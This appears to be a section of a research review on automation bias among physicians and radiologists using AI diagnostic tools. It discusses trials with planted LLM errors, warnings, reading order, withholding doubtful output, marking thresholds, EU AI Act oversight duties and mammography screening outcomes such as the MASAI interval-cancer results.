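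The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations had no planted errors for 22 of the physicians, but for the other 22 the researchers had inserted errors into those for three of the cases. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them, according to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

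| Measure | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Reviewers assigned the scores without knowing which group each physician was in.

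Both measures average over all six cases, which understates the effect of the wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received the same sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 points in diagnostic accuracy. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap would be larger among physicians who looked at the advice.

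Those 28 points are not all harm, because the comparison group saw correct advice on the same cases and no group worked unaided.

After 20 hours of training, physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to errors they were supposed to be able to catch. The training may still have helped. Both groups took the course, so the trial could not compare them with untrained physicians, who might have done much worse. The course taught physicians to evaluate AI output in general. A trial could test more specific training by randomly assigning some physicians to practice on cases with planted errors and receive feedback on the errors they missed.

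### A stated accuracy with a traffic light

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured signal.

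According to the registry entry by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the signal's color. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that information about reliability can help physicians, but the accuracy figure may have contributed little or nothing, because the same group saw both and only the signals varied from case to case. The score also appears to combine cases with right and wrong recommendations, so some of the gain could have come from physicians accepting more of the right ones.

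The signal may also work less well on mistakes that a language model makes itself. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, and other models may easily detect an error that none of them would have made. When ChatGPT makes a mistake, models trained on similar material could make the same one and rate the wrong recommendation highly. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1. A green signal on a wrong diagnosis would give physicians another reason to accept it. Some designs go further and withhold output that the AI rates as doubtful.

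### When a warning costs more than it saves

A warning can make clinicians ignore correct output as well as wrong output. If a warning had made the clinicians in the laryngeal study a quarter less responsive to all output, it would have prevented about 0.7 of the 2.9 points lost to wrong output but removed about 2.5 of the 9.9 points gained from correct output. The overall gain would have fallen from 7 points to a little over 5.

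To improve accuracy overall, a warning has to be selective. If it removes a share $l$ of the loss from wrong output and a share $g$ of the gain from correct output, it helps only if

$$\frac{l}{g}>\frac{pG}{(1-p)L}$$

where $p$, $G$ and $L$ are the share of correct output, the gain and the loss, as before. For the laryngeal model, the right-hand side is about 3.4, so a warning that prevented a third of the loss could sacrifice no more than about a tenth of the gain. If the model were right 90% of the time with the same $G$ and $L$, the figure would be about 15. The more accurate the AI, the more precisely a warning has to target its errors, and a general reminder that the AI can be wrong contains nothing to target them with.

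Kunar and Watson's strong warning reduced errors when the box was wrong. Participants did not miss measurably more cancers inside correct boxes, although in the second experiment the warning made them less inclined to report cancer there. The task was unusually favourable to such a warning, because each mass was easy to recognise once a person looked at it, so participants could distrust the box and still confirm the cancer for themselves. A radiologist who distrusts a mark on an ambiguous shadow may not be able to settle the question by looking.

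### Awareness in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to understand the systems' limitations, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. The requirement covers AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, which includes most diagnostic software.

It does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for medical devices is 2 August 2028.

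Article 14 does not specify what share of AI errors overseers must catch. A manufacturer might try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the instructions or a short course, but the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A hospital that relies on its clinicians to catch the AI's errors should test whether they do, using cases with known diagnoses, including some where the AI is wrong, and comparing the clinicians' readings with and without the AI.

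## Reading order and interface design

A warning does not change the software's display, so the clinician still has to find the errors. Developers can also change whether and when the output appears, what it shows, and what the clinician must do before accepting it.

### When the output appears

In concurrent reading, a wrong suggestion can steer a clinician who has not yet formed an opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which an AI ran during consultations, but only some physicians saw its suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Those who did not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most about 16 percentage points, and this difference could be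 due to chance (p = 0.09).

Human-first reading keeps the AI's output from influencing a clinician's initial judgment. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared it with AI-first reading among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-ray images of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then saw the results and could revise their answers. The reference standard was the majority verdict of 10 to 13 radiologists.

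| Measure | Concurrent | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which radiologists called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The human-first group did four points better when the AI output was wrong, but with so few radiologists the true difference could be from five points worse to 13 points better. The rows for clearer findings cover the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time.

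The human-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. In the six human-first studies by Cabitza and colleagues, clinicians deferred to the AI in 28% of disagreements. The final answers of Fogliato's human-first group are therefore nearly unaided, so the 66% is close to an unaided baseline. Reading first protected these radiologists from wrong output mostly because they rarely changed their answers, which also lowered their accuracy by two points when the AI was right. By the break-even formula, concurrent reading gives higher average accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of findings.

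Clinicians who diagnose a case before seeing the AI's answer do not always stay independent of it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had physicians diagnose 82 written cases of uncommon hormonal and metabolic diseases. Five specialists gave their own diagnoses, then reviewed the AI's and answered again. Three other specialists and three residents had the AI from the start. The AI's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 35 cases. The published percentages imply that each specialist who diagnosed first was right on at most three of those 35, while the physicians who had the AI from the start were right on three to 14.

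These were small, separate groups, so the gap may be due more to differences between the people than to the reading order. There are also reasons the human-first specialists might have deferred to the AI more than Fogliato's radiologists did. Junior specialists working alone were right in only 35% of cases, so they had few correct answers to defend, and the second round was spent reviewing the AI's diagnosis. The radiologists, by contrast, often spent little time on the AI's results after finishing their own reading.

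With a very accurate AI, reading order may matter little on average. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnostic cases, clinicians scored 85% with AI as a first opinion, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 75% with conventional resources only. The three-point gap between the orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher with AI as a first opinion (p = 0.026). The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who followed it more closely would tend to score higher. These averages don't show how clinicians did when the AI was wrong.

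The quality of the first read matters too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that a second radiologist's final decisions were 80.8% accurate when an AI had read the mammogram first and 85.0% accurate when another radiologist had. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists it replaced, with a specificity of 71.5% against 84.5%. The second radiologist corrected some of them, but at a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, about 208 of every 1,000 women would still be recalled with the AI reading first, compared with 168 with a radiologist reading first.

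### The cost of answering first

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the software's has less reason to anchor on the software's answer, but may anchor on their own. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people dislike reversing a decision they have already worked on, and that returning to a finished task takes effort. If the clinician first missed a cancer, this reluctance keeps the error in place even when the AI has marked the cancer correctly.

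The radiologists' requests for second opinions suggest a similar problem. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, the concurrent group wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time and the human-first group 6%. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreeing with the AI may have unsettled the concurrent group more, although the differences are imprecise and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

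In an emergency, physicians may also choose a first answer before they have all the evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a simulation in which physicians decided whether injured patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In about half of the decisions, they chose an initial answer after seeing the vital signs but before seeing the physical examination findings. Requiring physicians to answer before the AI's result appears could encourage them to defend a guess.

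The evidence on reading time is mixed. Fogliato's two groups both averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the true difference between the groups could be more than a minute in either direction. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, says that several studies found concurrent CAD faster than CAD used after the radiologist's own reading, with only slightly poorer performance.

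Clinicians' preferences also conflict. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* links radiologists' interest in AI to seeing its marks after their independent review. But Fogliato's radiologists who had tried this order rated how much it helped their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the concurrent group. If a hospital adopts human-first reading, its radiologists may click through the AI's results without looking at them.

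### Output only on request

Software can also keep its output hidden until the clinician asks for it. This saves time on easy cases, and a clinician who never opens a wrong result cannot follow it. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), eight of 29 participants kept the AI off for most of the experiment. Nearly half never opened its explanations, and the others looked at them for about four seconds.

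Showing AI output only on request leaves two problems. Clinicians are most likely to ask for help when they are unsure, which is also when they change their answers most readily, as the hesitant readers of skin lesions did. And a radiologist who has overlooked a cancer may feel no doubt and never ask, even though a correct AI mark would have helped.

The second problem also affects a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, he suggests that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. He based this on a study of 227 radiologists in which AI helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI output harmed performance.

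Neither source reports how often clinicians follow wrong output they asked to see. According to RSNA, Gommers and colleagues are running mammography reader studies that compare showing AI output immediately with showing it on request.

### Withholding output that is likely to be wrong

Selective prediction software hides any output it rates as likely to be wrong and tells the clinician that it has done so. Developers usually estimate the benefit by combining clinicians' past readings with the software's past predictions. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares several arrangements for diagnosing a severe lung condition on chest radiographs. The most accurate arrangement used the AI's diagnosis when it was certain and a physician's diagnosis otherwise. Its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 80.8% for physicians alone and 84.7%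 for the AI alone.

Such a calculation assumes that physicians read a case the AI has declined just as they would without AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Their 259 clinicians, from nine American states, treated patients with acute respiratory failure, as did those in the team's heat map experiment. Each clinician read nine case descriptions and decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

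The first three cases had no AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to see them with the wrong ones withheld. In place of a withheld prediction, the screen showed the message "the model defers to you". The second group also had to confirm that this message implied nothing about whether the patient had the disease. The table covers only the predictions the researchers classed as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong.

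| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated disease (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians left as much disease untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

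It is unclear how much accuracy recovered. With error rates of 42% and 41%, accuracy should be 58% or 59%, not 55%, presumably because each row comes from a separate statistical model. The paper compares both AI groups with the cases without AI but does not test the difference between 50% and 55%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could have contributed to the errors in both AI groups, though neither would easily explain why only one kind of error rose when predictions were withheld.

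Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the AI had found no disease. The other predictions on the screen may have mattered too. If the software reports that heart failure is likely but gives no prediction for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and the physician may treat only that.

Untreated disease rose mainly among clinicians new to AI. Compared with their own results without AI, it rose 13 points among the 181 who had never used a decision support tool in practice and two points among the 78 who had. The experienced users also recovered all of their lost accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, and the experienced users were more often male, older and physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause. Among physicians as a whole, untreated disease rose 11 points, about the same as among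 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so medical training alone did not prevent the increase.

The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A deployed tool doesn't have the true diagnosis, so it has to rely on a signal such as its own confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong.

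A classifier's confidence can be an imperfect signal of whether its findings are correct. Chapagai and colleagues tested a chest radiograph classifier at new hospitals. If the software had withheld the less confident half of its positive findings at the Vietnamese hospitals, it would still have shown 37% of the false findings, and 29% of the withheld findings would have been correct.

Withholding a correct prediction takes useful help away from clinicians, so the software has to be right often enough about which predictions to hide. In Jabbour's experiment, withholding a wrong prediction restored about five points of accuracy. In the team's earlier experiment with heat maps, predictions from the reasonably accurate model added about three points. If withholding a correct prediction only loses those three points, more than about 37% of the withheld predictions must be wrong for the design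 to help. If the message also lowers accuracy by seven points, as it did for the wrong predictions, the share rises to about 66%. These are rough figures from two different experiments, but they suggest that a tool that is poor at detecting its own errors could do harm by withholding output.

### Where to set the marking threshold

A lower marking threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but produces more false marks. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. At the higher threshold, it marks 80% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women's mammograms, which leaves 12 cancers unmarked and 994 healthy women with false marks. At the lower threshold, it marks 90% of the cancers and 30% of the healthy women's mammograms, which leaves 6 cancers unmarked and 2,982 healthy women with false marks.

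| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers left unmarked | 12 | 6 |
| Healthy women with a mark | 994 | 2,982 |
| Chance of cancer if marked | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Chance of cancer if unmarked | 0.13% | 0.09% |

If readers lost 32 points of sensitivity on unmarked cancers, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, wrong output would cause about four missed cancers at the higher threshold and two at the lower one. But the lower threshold would lengthen reading time. AuntMinnie reports that the same readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, so roughly 2,000 more marked mammograms could add as much as five hours. The actual increase is probably smaller, because most of those mammograms would have fewer than four marks, and heavily marked ones may be harder to read even without the marks.

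The lower threshold also makes each mark weaker evidence of cancer, and readers who see many false marks may start to dismiss marks, including correct ones. An unmarked mammogram becomes less likely to show a cancer, so readers have more reason to trust it, and the six cancers that remain unmarked could be harder to catch. The calculation above assumes that readers don't change their behavior in either way.

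A display threshold can also make findings with nearly the same AI score look very different on the screen. In Fogliato's study, radiologists saw a red flag beside any finding with an AI confidence of 60% or more. The concurrent group reported 20% of the findings that scored just below 60% and 48% of those that scored just above it. The human-first group reported 25% and 40%. That group rarely changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of its 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. Subtracting that rise from the concurrent group's 28-point rise leaves 13 points as a rough estimate of the flag's influence.

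Reading order made little difference when the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care. The concurrent group reported these findings 67% of the time and the human-first group 65%. For other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into urgent findings, and they propose a different threshold for each type of finding. They made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation.

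### Showing how certain the AI is

The concurrent radiologists could see the exact confidence score beside each flag and still responded to the flag, so showing the score may not be enough to prevent that response. A display could show only the score, but the reader would then have to decide what a score of 58% means.

Few tests with clinicians isolate the effect of displaying uncertainty, and even the promising trial of traffic-light signals by Qazi and colleagues combined the signals with a stated accuracy. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified 200 breast lesions twice without AI, six weeks apart. This repeat reading, which most studies lack, is useful because it shows how much the radiologists' answers vary on their own. But they saw cropped images of the lesions, so the experiment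 can't test whether displaying uncertainty helps radiologists find a cancer that the AI has left unmarked.

The experiments by Bernstein and Novotny only weakly support outlining regions, deleting AI results and listing several diagnoses. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* argues that manufacturers should at least state in their product information how each display mode could affect reading.

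### Reasons and checks before acceptance

Cognitive forcing refers to designs that discourage users from quickly accepting an AI's answer, for example by delaying the answer or asking why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong overrelied on it less often than people who saw explanations. Participants also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) adds that forcing can make people reject correct advice more often.

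*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites the closest evidence from medicine, an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If that holds for diagnosis, forcing would work least well on the clinicians who most need it.

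It also matters which decisions clinicians have to explain. Fogliato and colleagues propose that radiologists write down why they disagree with a confident AI on a critical finding. This could stop them from carelessly dismissing correct output, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so more radiologists could switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the AI is wrong. To protect correct first answers, the software would have to ask for a reason when clinicians change their first answer, such as the feature of the image that changed their mind.

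A different approach is to run the AI after the clinician has finished the report and show only possible omissions. A missing mark then can't shorten the search, because the search is over, and the software never suggests deleting a finding. It can still lead a radiologist to add a false finding. Radiologists might also search less carefully if they expect the software to catch what they miss.

The closest evidence for a check that shows clinicians only what they missed comes from studies in which the AI appeared after an initial diagnosis. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* reviews 20 of these studies, mostly on lung nodules. In one, residents' area under the curve rose from 0.77 to 0.90, while board-certified radiologists did not improve significantly. Readers in these studies could change their first answer in either direction, so the studies don't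 test the protection that comes from showing only omissions.

*Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) notes that independent reading and delayed output reduce the time AI could save. A hospital that buys AI mainly for speed therefore has a reason to avoid these designs, which preserve the clinician's own search.

| Design | Error it targets | Evidence | Cost |
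|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first reading | Anchoring on wrong output | 66% against 62% accuracy on wrong output in Fogliato and colleagues, possibly by chance; opposite pattern in Huang and colleagues | Fewer corrections; may take longer |
| Output on request | Influence on cases the clinician can read alone | Some pathology participants rarely used the AI; effect on wrong output unclear | No help with cancers the clinician overlooks without doubt |
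| Withholding doubtful output | Acceptance of wrong output | Accuracy of 55% against 50% in Jabbour and colleagues, with wrong output chosen from the true diagnoses | More untreated disease than without AI; loss of some correct output |
| Lower marking threshold | Missed cancers without a mark | Inferred from losses on unmarked cancers | More false marks; longer reading |
| Displayed certainty | Equal trust in strong and weak output | Gain of 7.6 points in Qazi and colleagues, together with stated accuracy | Confident errors become more persuasive |
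| Forced reasons | Quick acceptance | Worked in some experiments outside medicine; failed in psychiatric risk decisions | Frustration; more rejection of correct output |
| Check for omissions after the report | Shortened search and withdrawn findings | Indirect, from AI shown after a first diagnosis | False additions; extra time; possibly a less careful first search |

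## How much accuracy is lost in clinical practice

The 32-point loss of sensitivity that Taib and colleagues measured applies only to cancers the AI missed. Those made up 14 of their 60 cases, but in a screening programme they might affect about one woman in a thousand. The harm in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much each wrong output lowers clinicians' accuracy. Researchers can replace an experiment's error rate with a realistic one, but it is much harder to know whether each error would lower accuracy by the same amount in a clinic.

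### What changes outside the laboratory

Enriched test sets and planted errors greatly overstate how many patients get wrong output. Planted errors probably also overstate how much each error lowers accuracy, because researchers often plant them on images that people read correctly on their own. Real software tends to fail on hard images, which people more often misread even without AI. On the other hand, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* points out that a high share of cancers may make readers more vigilant. Vigilant readers should catch more of the AI's errors than readers in routine screening would.

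Readers in an experiment may check results less carefully than they would at work, because no patient suffers if they accept a wrong one. In RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, Jessie Gommers says it is important that radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. But accountability can also make false alarms more harmful, as when readers in the aneurysm study felt obliged to follow up marks they doubted.

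Earlier mammograms give a radiologist evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A shadow that has grown since the last screening is suspicious even if the AI didn't mark it. A marked shadow that has stayed the same for years is probably harmless. Experiments that leave out earlier images therefore probably overstate how much accuracy radiologists lose when the AI misses a cancer or marks something harmless.

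A second reader also provides protection, but much less if both readers see the same AI output. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reader missed 29% of the cancers that the AI left unmarked when reading without AI, and 61% when reading with it. If two such readers' misses were independent and the programme recalled a woman when either reader was suspicious, it would miss about 8% of these cancers without AI and 37% with it.

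| Who sees the AI output | Unmarked cancers that both readers miss | Loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reader | 8% | – |
| One reader | 18% | 9 points |
| Both readers | 37% | 29 points |

When both readers see the AI output, the loss is nearly as large as the 32 points for a single reader. These figures only illustrate the principle, because real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers and many programmes settle disagreements by arbitration.

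Other differences suggest that experiments understate the loss. In the test set used by Taib and colleagues, 14 of the 20 unmarked mammograms contained cancer. In ordinary screening, the share would be only about one in 750 at the higher of the two marking thresholds compared earlier. A radiologist who searches every unmarked mammogram carefully will almost always find nothing, and may gradually search less. Clinicians also tend to trust a tool more when it is seldom wrong, so each of its rare errors could lower their accuracy more. These effects are inferred from how people learn, because the experiments were too short to test them. The Swedish ECG study is consistent with this inference, since physicians there corrected a smaller share of a more reliable program's errors.

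Long-term use of AI could also weaken the skill clinicians need to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI detected adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, an experiment that compares aided and unaided readings on the same day would miss part of the harm, because the unaided readings would already be worse.

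### One thousand women at screening

Suppose, as in the example of marking thresholds, that six of every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the AI marks 80% of the cancers. It then misses 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women. If clinicians' accuracy on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, the wrong output causes 0.38 extra missed cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,600 women screened.

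The AI makes up for this if it raises sensitivity on the marked cancers by at least 8 percentage points, since 8% of 4.8 is also 0.38. The table shows how the result depends on the AI's sensitivity.

| AI sensitivity | Cancers marked | Cancers unmarked | Extra cancers missed | Gain on marked cancers that offsets the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.58 | 13.7 points |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 8.0 points |
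| 90% | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 3.6 points |

In MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading, according to Sánchez. The difference of 1.4 is more than three times the hypothetical loss of 0.38. It is also net of any such loss, so if that loss did occur in the trial, AI must have helped find about 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women.

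The estimate of 0.38 cancers lost per 1,000 women is probably too high for most programmes, because it assumes that radiologists working alone would find 71% of the cancers that the AI misses. If they would find only 30%, and the AI led them to miss the same proportion of those, their detection rate for these cancers would fall by about 14 percentage points, a loss of 0.16 cancers per 1,000 women. Growing trust in the tool would increase the loss.

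The estimated loss also depends on how a missed cancer is defined. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography AI on 115,973 NHS mammograms. It reports a sensitivity of only 54.1% for the AI and 43.7% for the first human reader, because it counts cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. The published detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, of which the AI missed nearly eight. Applying a 32-point loss to all eight would be misleading, because many were probably invisible at screening and no radiologist would have found them even without the AI. The result would be a loss of 2.5 cancers per 1,000 women, a third of the number the first readers found.

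### Older CAD in American clinics

American clinics widely adopted older computer-aided detection (CAD) before researchers knew its effect in practice. Of 43 mammography facilities in three states, seven introduced R2 ImageChecker, a CAD system, between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists then recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer.

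The extra recalls, about 31 per 1,000 mammograms, would be expected if false marks persuaded radiologists to recall healthy women. The seven facilities had similar patients and radiologists before and after the change, so a different mix of people is unlikely to explain the increase. But the data recorded only whether a facility was using CAD that month and didn't link each recall to a mark, so they can't show how many of the recalled women had a suspicious area that the radiologist would have acted on anyway.

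Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 and did not find the earlier rise in false alarms. Specificity was 91.6% with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 91.4% without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD.

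The result most relevant to wrong output comes from 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because the same radiologists read both ways, the difference cannot be due to weaker radiologists using CAD more. If CAD missed a fifth of the cancers, and sensitivity fell by 32 points on those and stayed the same on the others, overall sensitivity would fall by about 6 points, which is about the difference observed.

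Lehman and colleagues consider the same explanation, because readers in an earlier experiment overlooked visible cancers more often when CAD didn't mark them. But they warn that the result comes from a subgroup and that radiologists may have used CAD on harder mammograms. The analysis doesn't separate the cancers that CAD marked from those it missed. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 230 of those would have shown cancer, so the difference depends on roughly 15 cancers.

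Both sets of results show that CAD did not perform as well in these clinics as its test-set results had suggested. They are weaker evidence about why, and current AI marks far fewer healthy areas than CAD did, so we can't assume that current AI would cause the same extra recalls or 6-point loss.

### Second readers after a wrong first read

In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The 2026 double-reading cohort, from Strasbourg, tested what happens when AI replaces the first radiologist. Four second readers each assessed 220 women's mammograms with a first reader's boxes already on the images. The first reader was the AI for a random half of the cases and one of five radiologists for the rest. The AI's boxes looked the same as the radiologists', and in half the cases the second reader did not know whether the AI or a radiologist had drawn them.

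Final decisions were less accurate when the AI did the first reading, but the second readers seemed better at correcting the AI's mistakes than at correcting a colleague's. The paper uses two analyses to separate these findings.

Replacing the first radiologist with AI changes how often the first read is wrong and may also change how the second reader treats it. When both changes are included (the total effect), the odds of a correct final decision were 0.75 times as high with AI first as with a radiologist first (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). When whether the first read was right is held constant to isolate the second reader's response (the controlled direct effect), the odds were 2.14 times as high with AI first (1.45 to 3.15).

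An odds ratio of 2.14 corresponds to a smaller ratio of probabilities. If second readers corrected 40% of a colleague's errors, for example, they would correct 59% of the AI's. In the study, the AI was wrong about roughly 26 breasts in 100, and human first readers about 15. At those rates, the second reader would correct 15 of the AI's errors and leave 11, but correct six of a colleague's and leave nine. More errors would therefore remain when the AI read first, even though the second reader corrected a larger share of them.

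This doesn't prove that radiologists were more sceptical of the AI, because its errors may have been easier to spot. Controlling for whether the first read was correct doesn't make the errors equally difficult. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications but 21% of those on benign masses. Better evidence that attitude mattered comes from randomising whether second readers were told who had read first. Corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when they were told (p = 0.029). The second readers had received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which most radiologists in a busy clinic may not have in mind.

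Scepticism led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but they dismissed none that a radiologist had correctly marked. Final sensitivity was 85.2% with AI first and 90.7% with a radiologist first. If each group had about half of the readings of cancers, accepting those 13 marks would have raised the AI-first sensitivity to about 92%. The lower sensitivity in the AI-first group therefore came from readers rejecting correct AI output rather than following incorrect output.

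Second readers corrected missed cancers less often than false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, they found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and cleared 193 of the 394 healthy breasts that the first reader had marked (49%). All second readers assessed the images with a first reader's boxes, so it is unclear how many of the other 32 cancers they would have found without them.

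### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were visible on the mammogram, and others grew afterwards. A rise in interval cancers would be a warning that AI was causing radiologists to miss disease.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports this outcome for MASAI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it also marked suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were in the group with AI and 52,872 in the group without.

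| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly excluded an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

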